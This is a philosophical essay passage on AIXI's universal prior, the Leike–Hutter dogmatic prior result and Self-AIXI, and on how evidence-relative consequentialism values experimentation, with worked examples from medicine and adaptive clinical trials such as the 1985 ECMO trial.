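In the setting of Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action a, and the environment returns a percept x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. An environment is *computable* if some program q can play its part, reading the actions so far and printing the next percept. The program can use the whole history, so an environment may change its rules after a thousand cycles, or punish the agent now for something it did long ago. Bandits, Markov decision processes and chess opponents all belong to this class. (Chance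 comes in through programs that each fix how the chance events turn out.)

AIXI gives each program q that might be its environment a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. This weight is the probability that fair coin flips would produce the program's bits. No program is the beginning of another, so the total weight cannot exceed 1.

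Several programs can produce the same environment, and the shortest of them has the largest weight. That program's length is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also gives an equivalent definition that lists the environments themselves and assigns environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)).

Adding up the weights gives the mixture ξ:

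ξ(x₁…x_m | a₁…a_m) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), with the sum running over every program q that prints x₁…x_m in reply to the actions a₁…a_m.

AIXI learns by removing from the sum any program whose output differs from what AIXI has seen. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, as Bayes' rule requires.

In cycle t of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI takes the action aₜ that attains the first maximum in

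max_{aₜ} Σ_{xₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{xₜ₊₁} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (rₜ + … + r_m) · ξ(x₁…x_m | a₁…a_m).

This is backward induction again. The sums average over what AIXI might observe, and each maximum picks the best action given everything AIXI will have observed by then. If all the maxima came first, AIXI would have to commit itself to a fixed series of actions and could not profit from anything it learned. (No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because it runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.)

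Ray Solomonoff, who invented the prior for predicting sequences, proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities. For a binary sequence, the expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 × K plus a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is roughly 350, and once the errors have reached that total, the remaining predictions must be nearly right. The result carries over to AIXI, but only for the actions it takes. As Leike and Hutter note, AIXI learns the value of its own behaviour but generally not the value of the alternatives.

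### Paying to find out which world it is in

A mixture of two environments shows how AIXI can give up immediate reward for information. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. A's shortest program is 10 bits long and B's is 12. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference matters.) B therefore has a quarter of A's weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

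On a single pull, the right lever is worth 0.2 and the left lever 0.5. With five pulls to go, pulling left throughout gives 2.5, while pulling right first gives

0.2 × (1 + 4 × 1) + 0.8 × (0 + 4 × 0.5) = 2.6.

The inner maxima select the right lever for the other four pulls after a payout, and the left lever otherwise. AIXI gives up an expected 0.3 on the first pull to learn which environment it is in, although the formula contains no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. With four pulls left, both plans have an expected total of 2, and with fewer than four, AIXI never pulls the right lever.

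The program lengths matter as much as the horizon. If B's program were three bits longer, the odds against B would be 32 to 1, and AIXI would experiment only with at least 33 pulls left. Each additional bit doubles the number of later pulls needed to justify the test.

Some environments don't allow a test. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the two hypotheses differ on which action leads where. Any action an uninformed agent takes has the worst possible result under one of them. Hutter concludes that no agent can come close to the best achievable return in every environment. Here AIXI can only follow the hypothesis with the greater weight.

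### Three views of where a prior comes from

Evidence-relative consequentialism weights outcomes by the probabilities that the evidence supports. A Bayes-adaptive agent such as AIXI weights them by the probabilities that follow from its own prior. Whether this makes the agent's acts right depends on what standard, if any, a prior must meet.

Subjective Bayesians, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, require only coherence. The agent's probabilities must obey the axioms, so that no set of bets it considers fair is certain to lose money, and it must update by Bayes' rule. Almost any prior meets these requirements. A second doctor, who has seen no cases, might start out as if she had watched the new treatment fail 98 patients out of 98, and so put its success rate at 0.01. She will prescribe it to none of her 100 patients, and relative to her prior she is right not to. Subjective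 Bayesianism thus makes the standard belief-relative, in Parfit's sense.

Subjectivists usually reply that shared data will swamp such differences between priors. After 10,000 trials with 8,000 cures, the doctor with the uniform prior would estimate the success rate at 0.800 and the pessimist at 0.792. This is a good reply when the data arrive whatever the doctor prescribes, but the pessimist can get her data only by prescribing a treatment that she thinks is useless.

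In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends a view that suits evidence-relative consequentialism better. On his view, the *evidential probability* of a hypothesis is its probability conditional on everything the agent knows, starting from an initial distribution that measures something like how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation. That distribution is not anybody's degree of belief, so the pessimistic doctor can be coherent and still have the wrong probabilities. But Williamson gives no formula for the initial distribution, so a designer who accepts his view knows what the agent's prior should match without knowing which numbers to use.

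Hutter argues that symmetry principles can settle priors in some fields, such as statistical physics, but that only Occam's razor is general enough to settle them in every situation. He presents Solomonoff's simplicity-based prior as the solution to the problem of choosing priors, which subjectivists left open. If he is right, then 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives Williamson's initial distribution, and AIXI maximises expected value given the evidence in the full sense.

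Solomonoff's convergence theorem is a reason to give every computable environment some positive weight, but not to think that simple environments are more probable. The same proof works for any prior that gives them all positive weight, however lopsided the weights are, and only the size of the bound changes.

A program's length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Switching machines changes lengths by at most the length of a translator between them, but a 100-bit translator can still change the ratio between two weights by a factor of about 10³⁰. For pure prediction the harm is limited, because switching adds only a bounded number of errors. In 2003 Hutter expected much the same for AIXI, and wrote that the agent depends "slightly" on the choice of machine.

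### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can determine everything AIXI does. They call a prior *universal* if it gives positive weight to every environment in the class. For any given policy, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

1. They take any computable policy π (a rule that some program can follow) and any universal mixture ξ.
2. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν pays 0 for ever. They call this outcome hell.
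3. They mix the two into ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The new mixture is still universal, because every environment keeps some weight. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees as long as it follows π, so no observation can shift weight between them. The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is the weighted average of its future rewards. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth exactly as much as it was under ξ. This proves the theorem that the action π prescribes is the only optimal one as long as following π is worth more than ε.

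With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell, and it obeys any policy it expects to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. A much weaker dogma is enough to keep the doctor from ever trying the new treatment. Let π be "always prescribe the known treatment", which is worth 0.6 per patient, and let ε be 0.5. She then assigns probability 2/3 to the dogma that if she ever prescribes the new treatment, neither that patient nor any later one will recover. Even if she expects the new treatment to cure everyone if the dogma is false, trying it is worth at most 1/3 per patient to her, less than the 0.6 from the known treatment.

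She makes no mistake in planning. She updates by Bayes' rule and values information correctly. But she can test the belief only by risking the outcome it predicts, so the information isn't free and Good's theorem gives her no reason to seek it.

Leike and Hutter show how badly such an agent can do on an easy task. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the dogma prescribes a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. But a version of AIXI that cares only about the next reward does fine. Leike and Hutter describe it as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Presumably it disobeys the first time it can foresee that the prescribed guess is wrong, since disobeying can't lower its next reward, and the dogma is refuted when hell doesn't follow.

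They also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. It comes from a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's m actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents a time-limited version of AIXI from acting.

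### What the dogmatic agent gets wrong

On the belief-relative view, the dogmatic agent always acts rightly. An evidence-relative consequentialist will want to disagree, but can't use the argument that worked for Bob and the rotten hamburger, which was that Bob had evidence in front of him that his belief was false. The dogmatic agent has overlooked no evidence. It could read every medical textbook ever written and its confidence in hell would not change, because ν predicts the same textbooks as ξ.

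So if the agent has the wrong probabilities, the error must lie in how plausible it found hell before it had any evidence. A follower of Williamson can say this, since on his view there is a fact about initial plausibility, but a subjective Bayesian can't. Given this result, I think anyone who wants to call Bayes-adaptive agents evidence-relative must accept either that some coherent priors are wrong in themselves or that an agent that forever refuses to test a groundless fear may be doing exactly what its evidence supports.

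### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Besides relying on the prior, Hutter supported AIXI with a proof that it is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This sounds like a guarantee that doesn't depend on any weighting of the environments.

Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π does and 0 forever if it does anything else. A short program can run this environment, so it belongs to the class, and π beats the rival in it. No rival can therefore dominate π, even if π is "do nothing". Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial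 Intelligence*, accordingly lists Pareto optimality among the standards that are too weak to be useful.

AIXI was also claimed to be the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its expected return across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition, provided that the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine to define the prior. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores very close to the maximum under some universal prior.

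AIXI still maximises expected return relative to its own prior. Hutter anticipated this fallback in 2003, when he suggested regarding AIXI as "optimal by construction", as statisticians regard the Gittins solution to a bandit problem with a uniform prior. The comparison is fair, but optimality in this sense is only as good as the prior. Leike and Hutter accept this and call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. The abstract of the current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), still describes AIXI as "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and as an agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments. The second description is true in general only if "optimally" means relative to AIXI's prior.

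### Natural machines

One reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and in an ordinary programming language a simplicity prior gives the dogmatic belief little weight. Each ordinary program has a twin with an added clause that gives no reward from then on if the agent ever departs from π. If the clause takes 50 bits to write, the twin has about a million-billionth of the original's weight. Another twin rewards the same departure forever, and its clause should be about as long, so the two twins' effects on the expected value of departing should roughly cancel.

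This is a reasonable explanation of why the dogma is silly, though it relies on simplicity because coherence could not show this. But it assumes that ordinary languages are the right way to measure simplicity, and attempts to justify that assumption have not succeeded. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines simulate them. He imagined moving at random between machines, with a move more likely when the program translating between them was short, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. Leike and Hutter report that none exists.

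Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. This moves the problem to the choice of reference machine, and it may not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, a seven-bit translator is enough to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine. The translator in the other direction must describe π, ε and the ordinary machine, so it is long if π is complicated and short if π is "do nothing".

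An evidence-relative consequentialist can choose without knowing exactly which machine is natural, though, if every reasonable candidate would lead to the same choice. In the two-lever example, they might well lead to different choices, since a difference of three bits changed the required number of pulls from five to 33. But with a thousand pulls left, the agent should try the right lever even if B's program is nine bits longer than A's. So the choice of machine matters most when the horizon is short or the two programs differ greatly in length.

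### Smaller classes of environments

The other reply is to have the agent consider only a class of environments in which no mistake is permanent, rather than all computable environments. Hutter reports that if a single policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then so does the policy that maximises expected return over a mixture of that class. Such classes include bandits, classification tasks and repeated games.

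Leike and Hutter name one class of environments that resists dogmatic priors, the *ergodic* Markov decision processes, where hell cannot exist because the agent can always get back to any state. Their exception also requires the agent to look further ahead as it ages. A constant discount factor does not meet this condition. With a factor of 0.9, for example, everything more than 22 steps away always carries less than a tenth of the total weight.

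The restriction has to apply to the agent's hypotheses, not just to its actual surroundings. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay on a poor arm of an ordinary bandit forever, because it still assigns substantial probability to the other arm leading to hell. The doctor in the original example avoids this problem because her prior covers only success rates between 0 and 1 and excludes any treatment that dooms later patients.

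She is surely entitled to leave that out, given what anyone knows about medicine. But that knowledge is itself a conclusion from evidence, and an agent with the dogmatic prior would not have drawn it from the same evidence. The restricted class works well as a model of someone who already knows a good deal, but it doesn't explain how an agent that starts out knowing nothing could justify the restriction.

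Some researchers instead add exploration that isn't optimal under the prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, for instance, has a long-run guarantee that holds whichever machine defines the prior. Leike and Hutter warn that it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that acts this way has stopped maximising expected value relative to its beliefs, so the method can't show that AIXI's prior was sound.

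### Predicting oneself

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as replacing planning entirely with the interaction of two mixture models, one over environments and one over policies the agent might be following. It takes the action with the highest predicted value in each cycle.

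The expectation now runs over the agent's own character as well as over the world, and this can change what information is worth. Return to the two levers with five pulls to go, and suppose the agent gives probability s to being the sort of agent that switches to the right lever after seeing it pay. Otherwise it expects to go back to the left. Trying the right lever is then worth

0.2 × [1 + 4s + 2(1 − s)] + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 + 0.4s,

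which beats 2.5 only if s is above 0.75. An agent that doubts it will use what it learns has less reason to learn it. The prior over policies therefore needs a justification too, and it is hard to see what simplicity alone could tell an agent about its own future conduct.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this requires Self-AIXI's policy to be among those it considers possible, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition is awkward because the policy depends on the mixture that has to contain it, but both 2025 papers offer constructions that satisfy it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It suggests adding epsilon-greedy exploration to Self-AIXI and proving a slightly weaker guarantee without those assumptions.

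### When the probabilities don't add up to one

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reconsider the expectation. They let an agent value whole histories by almost any utility function, which is closer than a sum of rewards to what consequentialists mean by the value of an outcome. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens in the very distant future makes little difference, because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might be able to press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t in cycle t. Pressing one cycle later always earns more, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

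Valuing whole histories exposes a gap in the universal mixture. Some programs print a few percepts and then nothing more, and no algorithm can exclude them all, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent's beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling the gap.

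One of their examples makes the difference concrete. In each cycle an agent can take action 1, which pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the percepts before the payment arrives. A reward in cycle t counts for 2^(−t) of its size. The ranking of the two policies depends on what the agent does with the missing probability:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
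|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 1 | 1.33 |
| Ignore it and rescale the rest | 1 | 2 |

In the middle row the worst possible reward is 1, because this environment never gives less, so even a pessimist prefers action 2. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the first two rows would always match. Wyeth and Hutter prove this in general, so the standard version of AIXI already acts as if it assumed the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open.

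For an evidence-relative consequentialist, the ignorance reading suggests that evidence may support only a range of probabilities. Each act then has a range of expected values, and the agent needs a further rule for choosing, such as the best-case or worst-case rule. Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. Rescaling would give each act a single expected value again, but the agent would need a reason to think that the evidence supports the rescaled probabilities.

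## Whether the benefits of later learning make the present act right

Two consequentialists can agree on every probability and still disagree about what the doctor should prescribe for the first patient. One counts only that patient's chance of recovery as the expected consequence of the prescription, while the other also counts the better prescriptions that the result will make possible for later patients. The formula for expected value doesn't settle which consequences to count, because what follows a first act depends partly on what the agent does next and on what she will know by then.

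### A test for the right drug

Jackson's drug case becomes a case about learning if Jill can run a test that shows whether drug A or drug C is the cure. As before, drug B is worth 40, the cure is worth 50, and the remaining drug kills the patient. The test reduces the value of the outcome by c, for example by causing the patient discomfort. Testing and then prescribing the cure is therefore worth 50 − c, so testing is best whenever c is below 10.

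The test doesn't cure anyone by itself, but Jill's later prescription is as much a consequence of it as the discomfort is, and she can expect to base that prescription on the result. Consequentialists therefore have no reason to evaluate the test as if she would still prescribe drug B, which her evidence supports now. On that assumption, testing would be worth 40 − c, and she should never test, however small c is.

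Taking later choices into account doesn't make every test worth running. Jill needs to be about 99% sure that a drug will cure the patient before prescribing it is better than prescribing B, so a test that is right 95% of the time is useless, because she would prescribe B whatever the result. If death counts as −100, the value Zimmerman gives it, the threshold falls to about 93%. The same test then raises the expected value from 40 to 42.5, so it is worth running if the discomfort it causes counts for less than 2.5.

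### The unread pamphlet

A view that ignores later choices can also imply that a careless act is right. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a householder refuses to give to Tuberculosis Aid and doesn't read the pamphlet that reveals its evil plans. Suppose instead that he gives at once, also without reading the pamphlet. Suppose too that a gift does 10 units of good if the group is honest and 100 units of harm if it isn't. Judging by the name alone, there is a 5% chance that it isn't, and reading the pamphlet reduces the total good by 0.1 units.

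Giving without reading has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and refusing has an expected value of 0. Reading first, and then giving only if the group is honest, has an expected value of 9.5 − 0.1 = 9.4. If we count the better choice that reading leads to as part of the value of reading, giving without reading is wrong. Otherwise, giving without reading has the highest expected value on the householder's present evidence, and so it is right.

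Expectable Consequentialism condemns the careless gift for a different reason, that a reasonable person would have glanced at the pamphlet first. But it approves the original householder's careless refusal. That refusal was wrong on the evidence he had taken in at the time, because refusing was worth 0 and reading first was worth 9.4. If we judge acts by present evidence and count later choices, then, both careless acts are wrong. They are careless because the householder passed up an easy way to choose better.

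### Which evidence counts for later acts

On Zimmerman's "Prospective View", an act is obligatory if and only if it is the best bet on the agent's present evidence. In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) agrees that obligations depend on what the agent can know but argues that Zimmerman relies on the wrong evidence for future acts.

His argument starts with Jill asking her colleague Jack, before she prescribes, what she ought to do. Jack knows that drug A is the cure, so the natural answer is "Give A." But if what Jill ought to do depends only on her present evidence, this answer is false, because that evidence still favours B. Zimmerman at first replied that Jack could still be justified in giving the advice, which makes good advice sound like a justified lie. He later took Jill to be asking what she ought to do when she prescribes, if she and Jack both do as they ought until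 then. Since Jack ought to share what he knows, "Give A" is the correct answer.

Kiesewetter then imagines that Jack refuses to help. Jill knows that if they had both done as they ought, she would be giving A or C, so B is certainly the wrong answer to the question Zimmerman attributes to her. Yet a conscientious doctor would now give B. Zimmerman used this kind of mismatch to reject the view that the facts determine obligation, so he can't easily dismiss it here.

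On Kiesewetter's own account, a fact is a reason for Jill to do something now only if it is part of her evidence now. It can be a reason for her to do something tomorrow if it would be part of her evidence by then, provided that she does everything she has decisive reason to do in the meantime.

*“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) gives an example. On the evening before Jill must prescribe, her evidence supports searching the literature overnight, and if she did, she would find that A is the cure. It is therefore already true that evening that she ought to give A the next day, although she can't yet know it. If she sleeps instead, and by morning it is too late to search, she ought to give B. She also doesn't have to act on the best evidence that anyone could have found. If the journals contain nothing useful but a former colleague happens to have the answer, and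 Jill has no reason to call him, she still ought to give B.

What Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on how she ought to search tonight, but whether she ought to search tonight depends only on the evidence she has tonight, so this is not circular.

If the right act is whatever Jill's evidence supports when she acts, it is unclear why she should look for more evidence. She could act rightly tomorrow in complete ignorance, even after destroying some of her evidence to make the decision easier. Kiesewetter answers in part that deliberating agents want to promote or protect things of value, as well as to reach a correct conclusion about what they ought to do. For a consequentialist, testing raises the expected value of the result by 10 − c, even though it doesn't make Jill's prescription any more right.

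### What this means for a Bayes-adaptive plan

The best plan for the doctor with four patients is to give the first one the new treatment, continue with it while it does well, and otherwise return to the known one. For both Zimmerman and Kiesewetter, present evidence determines what the first patient should get, but they differ about the second. If the new treatment will in fact cure the first patient, then on Kiesewetter's account the doctor already ought to give it to the second, although nobody can tell her so. On Zimmerman's account, her present obligation depends on present evidence, which supports only a conditional instruction to use the new treatment again if it works.

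Zimmerman's view allows the doctor to choose a conditional instruction, which makes later prescriptions depend on what she has learned by then, and her present evidence shows that this is her best option. His view doesn't require every later prescription to fit today's estimates. If it did, she would be planning open-loop and would never try the new treatment.

So the two philosophers seem to disagree about how to describe the later prescriptions rather than about whether to experiment. Bellman's equation has much the same structure as Kiesewetter's account. The agent makes the first choice using its present belief, and each later choice using the belief it would have by then if it had followed the best plan.

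### When free evidence doesn't help

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected value, assumes that the agent will use the information well. Suppose running the test itself lowers expected value by 2, and Jill knows that she may lose her nerve afterwards and prescribe B whatever the result. If f is the probability that she follows the result, testing has an expected value of 38 + 10f. This exceeds 40, the expected value of prescribing B without testing, only if f is above 0.2.

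Philosophers disagree about whether f should matter. Littlejohn sets out the two positions in *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice of Zimmerman's book of the same name. Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, including her own later failures. Possibilists, including Zimmerman, also consider what could happen if she went on to choose well. If f is 0.1, an actualist tells Jill not to test, while a possibilist tells her to test and then prescribe the cure, which she is able to do.

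A standard Bayes-adaptive agent reasons like a possibilist, because Bellman's equation values each act as if the agent will make the best available choice at every later step. Self-AIXI reasons like an actualist, because it predicts its own later actions. Actualism seems closer to evidence-relative consequentialism, since evidence about what one will do is evidence about what will happen. But it has the unattractive implication that an agent can escape a demanding duty by being the sort who wouldn't follow through. The two positions agree about any agent that reliably carries out its plan.

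Littlejohn gives a stranger example of evidence that an agent may not use well. A doctor can give a safe drug worth 40. Her old statistics professor brings two others, one a cure worth 80 and the other a poison worth −200. He will tell her which is the cure if she solves a probability problem. If she gets it wrong, he will decide at random whether to tell the truth. She answers "75%", and he names one of the two as the cure. Littlejohn thinks that someone bad at mathematics should give the safe drug, even if the named one is the best bet on her evidence.

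The doctor's problem is to find the chance that a defective widget came from a factory that makes 60% of all widgets and has a 6% defect rate, when the only other factory has a 3% rate. Her answer is correct, but if she has probability p of being right, the named drug is worth 140p − 60, which exceeds 40 only if p is above about 0.71. Littlejohn worries that this lets overconfident doctors gamble with their patients. On the evidence-relative view, however, p is the confidence that her record at such problems supports, not her own confidence, so an overconfident doctor who gives the named drug acts wrongly.

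### Caution, ignorance and bad news

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent values an option by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding the gain from each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of that chance.

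Take a safe option worth 5 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing at even odds. A free test comes out favourable half the time, which raises the gamble's chance of success to 0.8, and otherwise lowers it to 0.2. After a favourable result, the cautious agent values the gamble at 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 and takes it. Before the test, though, she faces a 0.4 chance of 10, a 0.5 chance of 5 and a 0.1 chance of nothing. She values this at

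0.9² × 5 + 0.4² × 5 = 4.85,

which is below the safe option's 5, so she declines the free test. An expected-value maximiser would take it, because it raises the expected value from 5 to 6.5. This agent's caution is a departure from evidence-relative consequentialism as defined here, which weights outcomes by their probabilities and nothing else.

Imprecise probabilities cause more trouble, because evidence may well support only a range. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails, so its expected value is 0.5. Jill also has evidence about an unrelated claim, but it only places the claim's probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend who has seen the coin offers to tell her, for free, whether "the coin landed heads" and the claim are either both true or both false. If he says they are, her probability for heads becomes the claim's probability, which is anywhere from 0.1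 to 0.9. If he says they aren't, her probability for heads has the same range.

Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. If Jill judges bets by the worst case in the range, the bet is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5, and she turns it down whatever her friend says. The free information has led her to give up a bet worth 0.5. An evidence-relative consequentialist who accepts ranges of probability therefore can't rely on Good's theorem without first saying how to choose when different probabilities in the range favor different acts.

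In the last kind of exception, the decision to look is itself evidence about the world. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, discusses a case from Patrick Maher. A psychologist named Finkelstein has put a coin in each of two closed boxes, one black and one white. A subject may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. She may first look in the white box for free. But Finkelstein has predicted whether she will look, and if he predicted that she would, he left the black box's coin heads up.

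Suppose she starts out thinking heads and tails equally likely, but would be 90% confident of heads once she had decided to look. Suppose also that the white box reveals so little that she would then bet whatever she saw. In *causal decision theory*, the value of an act depends only on what it brings about. Looking doesn't affect how the coin landed, so the calculation uses her original even odds. By those odds, looking leads to a bet worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Not looking leads to no bet, which is worth 0, so according to the theory she should not look.

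Dziurosz-Serafinowicz favours adding a rule that excludes an act if, once the agent had decided on it, some alternative would have a higher expected value. After deciding to look, the subject values the bet at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so looking passes. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, looking at free evidence always passes. In some other problems, however, the rule excludes every option.

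The doctor doesn't face this difficulty, because she learns about the new treatment's success rate from seeing the result, not from deciding to prescribe it. Causal decision theory agrees with Good's theorem whenever the decision to gather evidence provides no evidence itself.

### Who bears the cost

Jill's patient suffers the discomfort of the test, but he also gets the better drug. In the two-treatment example, the first patient bears the burden and other people benefit. The table shows each patient's chance of a cure under the best plan for four patients.

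| Patient | Known treatment throughout | Best plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| Second | 0.600 | 0.633 | +0.033 |
| Third | 0.600 | 0.650 | +0.050 |
| Fourth | 0.600 | 0.650 | +0.050 |

A consequentialist who counts every patient equally adds up the last column, finds a net gain of 0.033, and so gives the first patient the new treatment. The gains and losses fall on different people, but this does not affect the sum.

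Medical researchers face this problem on a large scale. Most clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random in fixed proportions. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out that with four treatments in equal proportions, three quarters of the patients don't get the best one. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* reports that Thompson was concerned in 1933 about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment.

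Villar, Bowden and Wason's *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares bandit designs with fixed randomisation in simulated trials. The bandit designs assign more patients to the better treatments but have much lower statistical *power*, the probability that a trial will detect a real difference. The Lancaster University blog post *Why Not Let Bandits in to Help in Clinical Trials?* cites their work for a rule that far outperforms Thompson sampling but has a power of only 42.8%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

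Giving more patients the better treatment can reduce a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 40%. If 100 patients are divided equally between them, about 55 recover, and the usual statistical test has roughly an 88% chance of detecting the difference. If 90 get the better treatment and 10 get the worse one, about 67 recover, but the power falls to about 46% because ten patients provide little information about the worse treatment.

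As of 2015, Villar and colleagues knew of no trial that had used a bandit design. One obstacle was computation. With three treatments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of 100 patients, backward induction would take more than a billion calculations by their formula. The Gittins index removes most of this computation but not the loss of statistical power. As a compromise, they propose keeping a fixed share of patients on the standard treatment and using a bandit rule to divide the rest among the new treatments. In a later chapter, Villar and Jacko add that bandit designs can produce biased estimates, and they illustrate modifications that reduce this problem too.

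Related randomised designs have been used in clinical trials. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two well-known trials, I-SPY 2 and BATTLE, that used a form of Thompson sampling to find out which groups of patients benefit from a therapy. The paper also reports that such designs remain rare and that statisticians still argue over them.

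Consequentialists should care about a trial's statistical power as well as how many of its patients are cured. In the doctor's problem, one person treats every patient and acts on everything she has learned. After a real trial, other doctors choose for patients outside it, and a weak result may not persuade them. A design that maximises cures inside the trial therefore maximises expected value only if the patients outside it have little to gain. That may be true of a rare disease, where the trial can include a large share of the people who have it. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues that researchers should prioritise the patients in the trial in such cases. Similarly, in the two-treatment example, the doctor shouldn't experiment at all if only three patients will ever come.

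### Twelve babies

A famous adaptive trial, published in 1985, tested ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) on critically ill newborns in Michigan. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers assigned treatments using a *randomised play-the-winner* rule, which in its simplest form works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball to choose a baby's treatment and put it back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for that treatment, and if not, they add one for the other treatment.

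All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one baby who received the conventional treatment died. Under the simple version of the rule, the urn would by then have held 13 balls for ECMO and one for the conventional treatment.

On uniform priors for both survival rates, these results give a probability of about 99% that ECMO is better. But if ECMO made no difference and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, with each equally likely to be that baby, the chance that it was the one on conventional treatment would be one in 12. That is above the usual threshold for statistical significance, one in 20. Robertson and colleagues report that the extreme imbalance helped to motivate a second trial, and *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that critics still cite the first trial as an argument against adaptive randomisation.

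The first trial was good for its own patients, but it left enough doubt that doctors assigned more babies to the conventional treatment in a second trial. A consequentialist has to count those babies too. If the first trial had assigned a few more babies to the conventional treatment, the second might not have been necessary, though one can hardly be sure of that.

### Duties to the present patient

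Many doctors would object to deciding this way, even if the expected values are right. They think a doctor owes her patient the treatment that is best for him, and may not give him a worse one because other people will benefit. Such a duty is compatible with Kiesewetter's suggestion that one ought to take the option with the greatest expected value if one has no stronger reason not to. But evidence-relative consequentialism rules it out, because on that view nothing can outweigh the best expected consequences.

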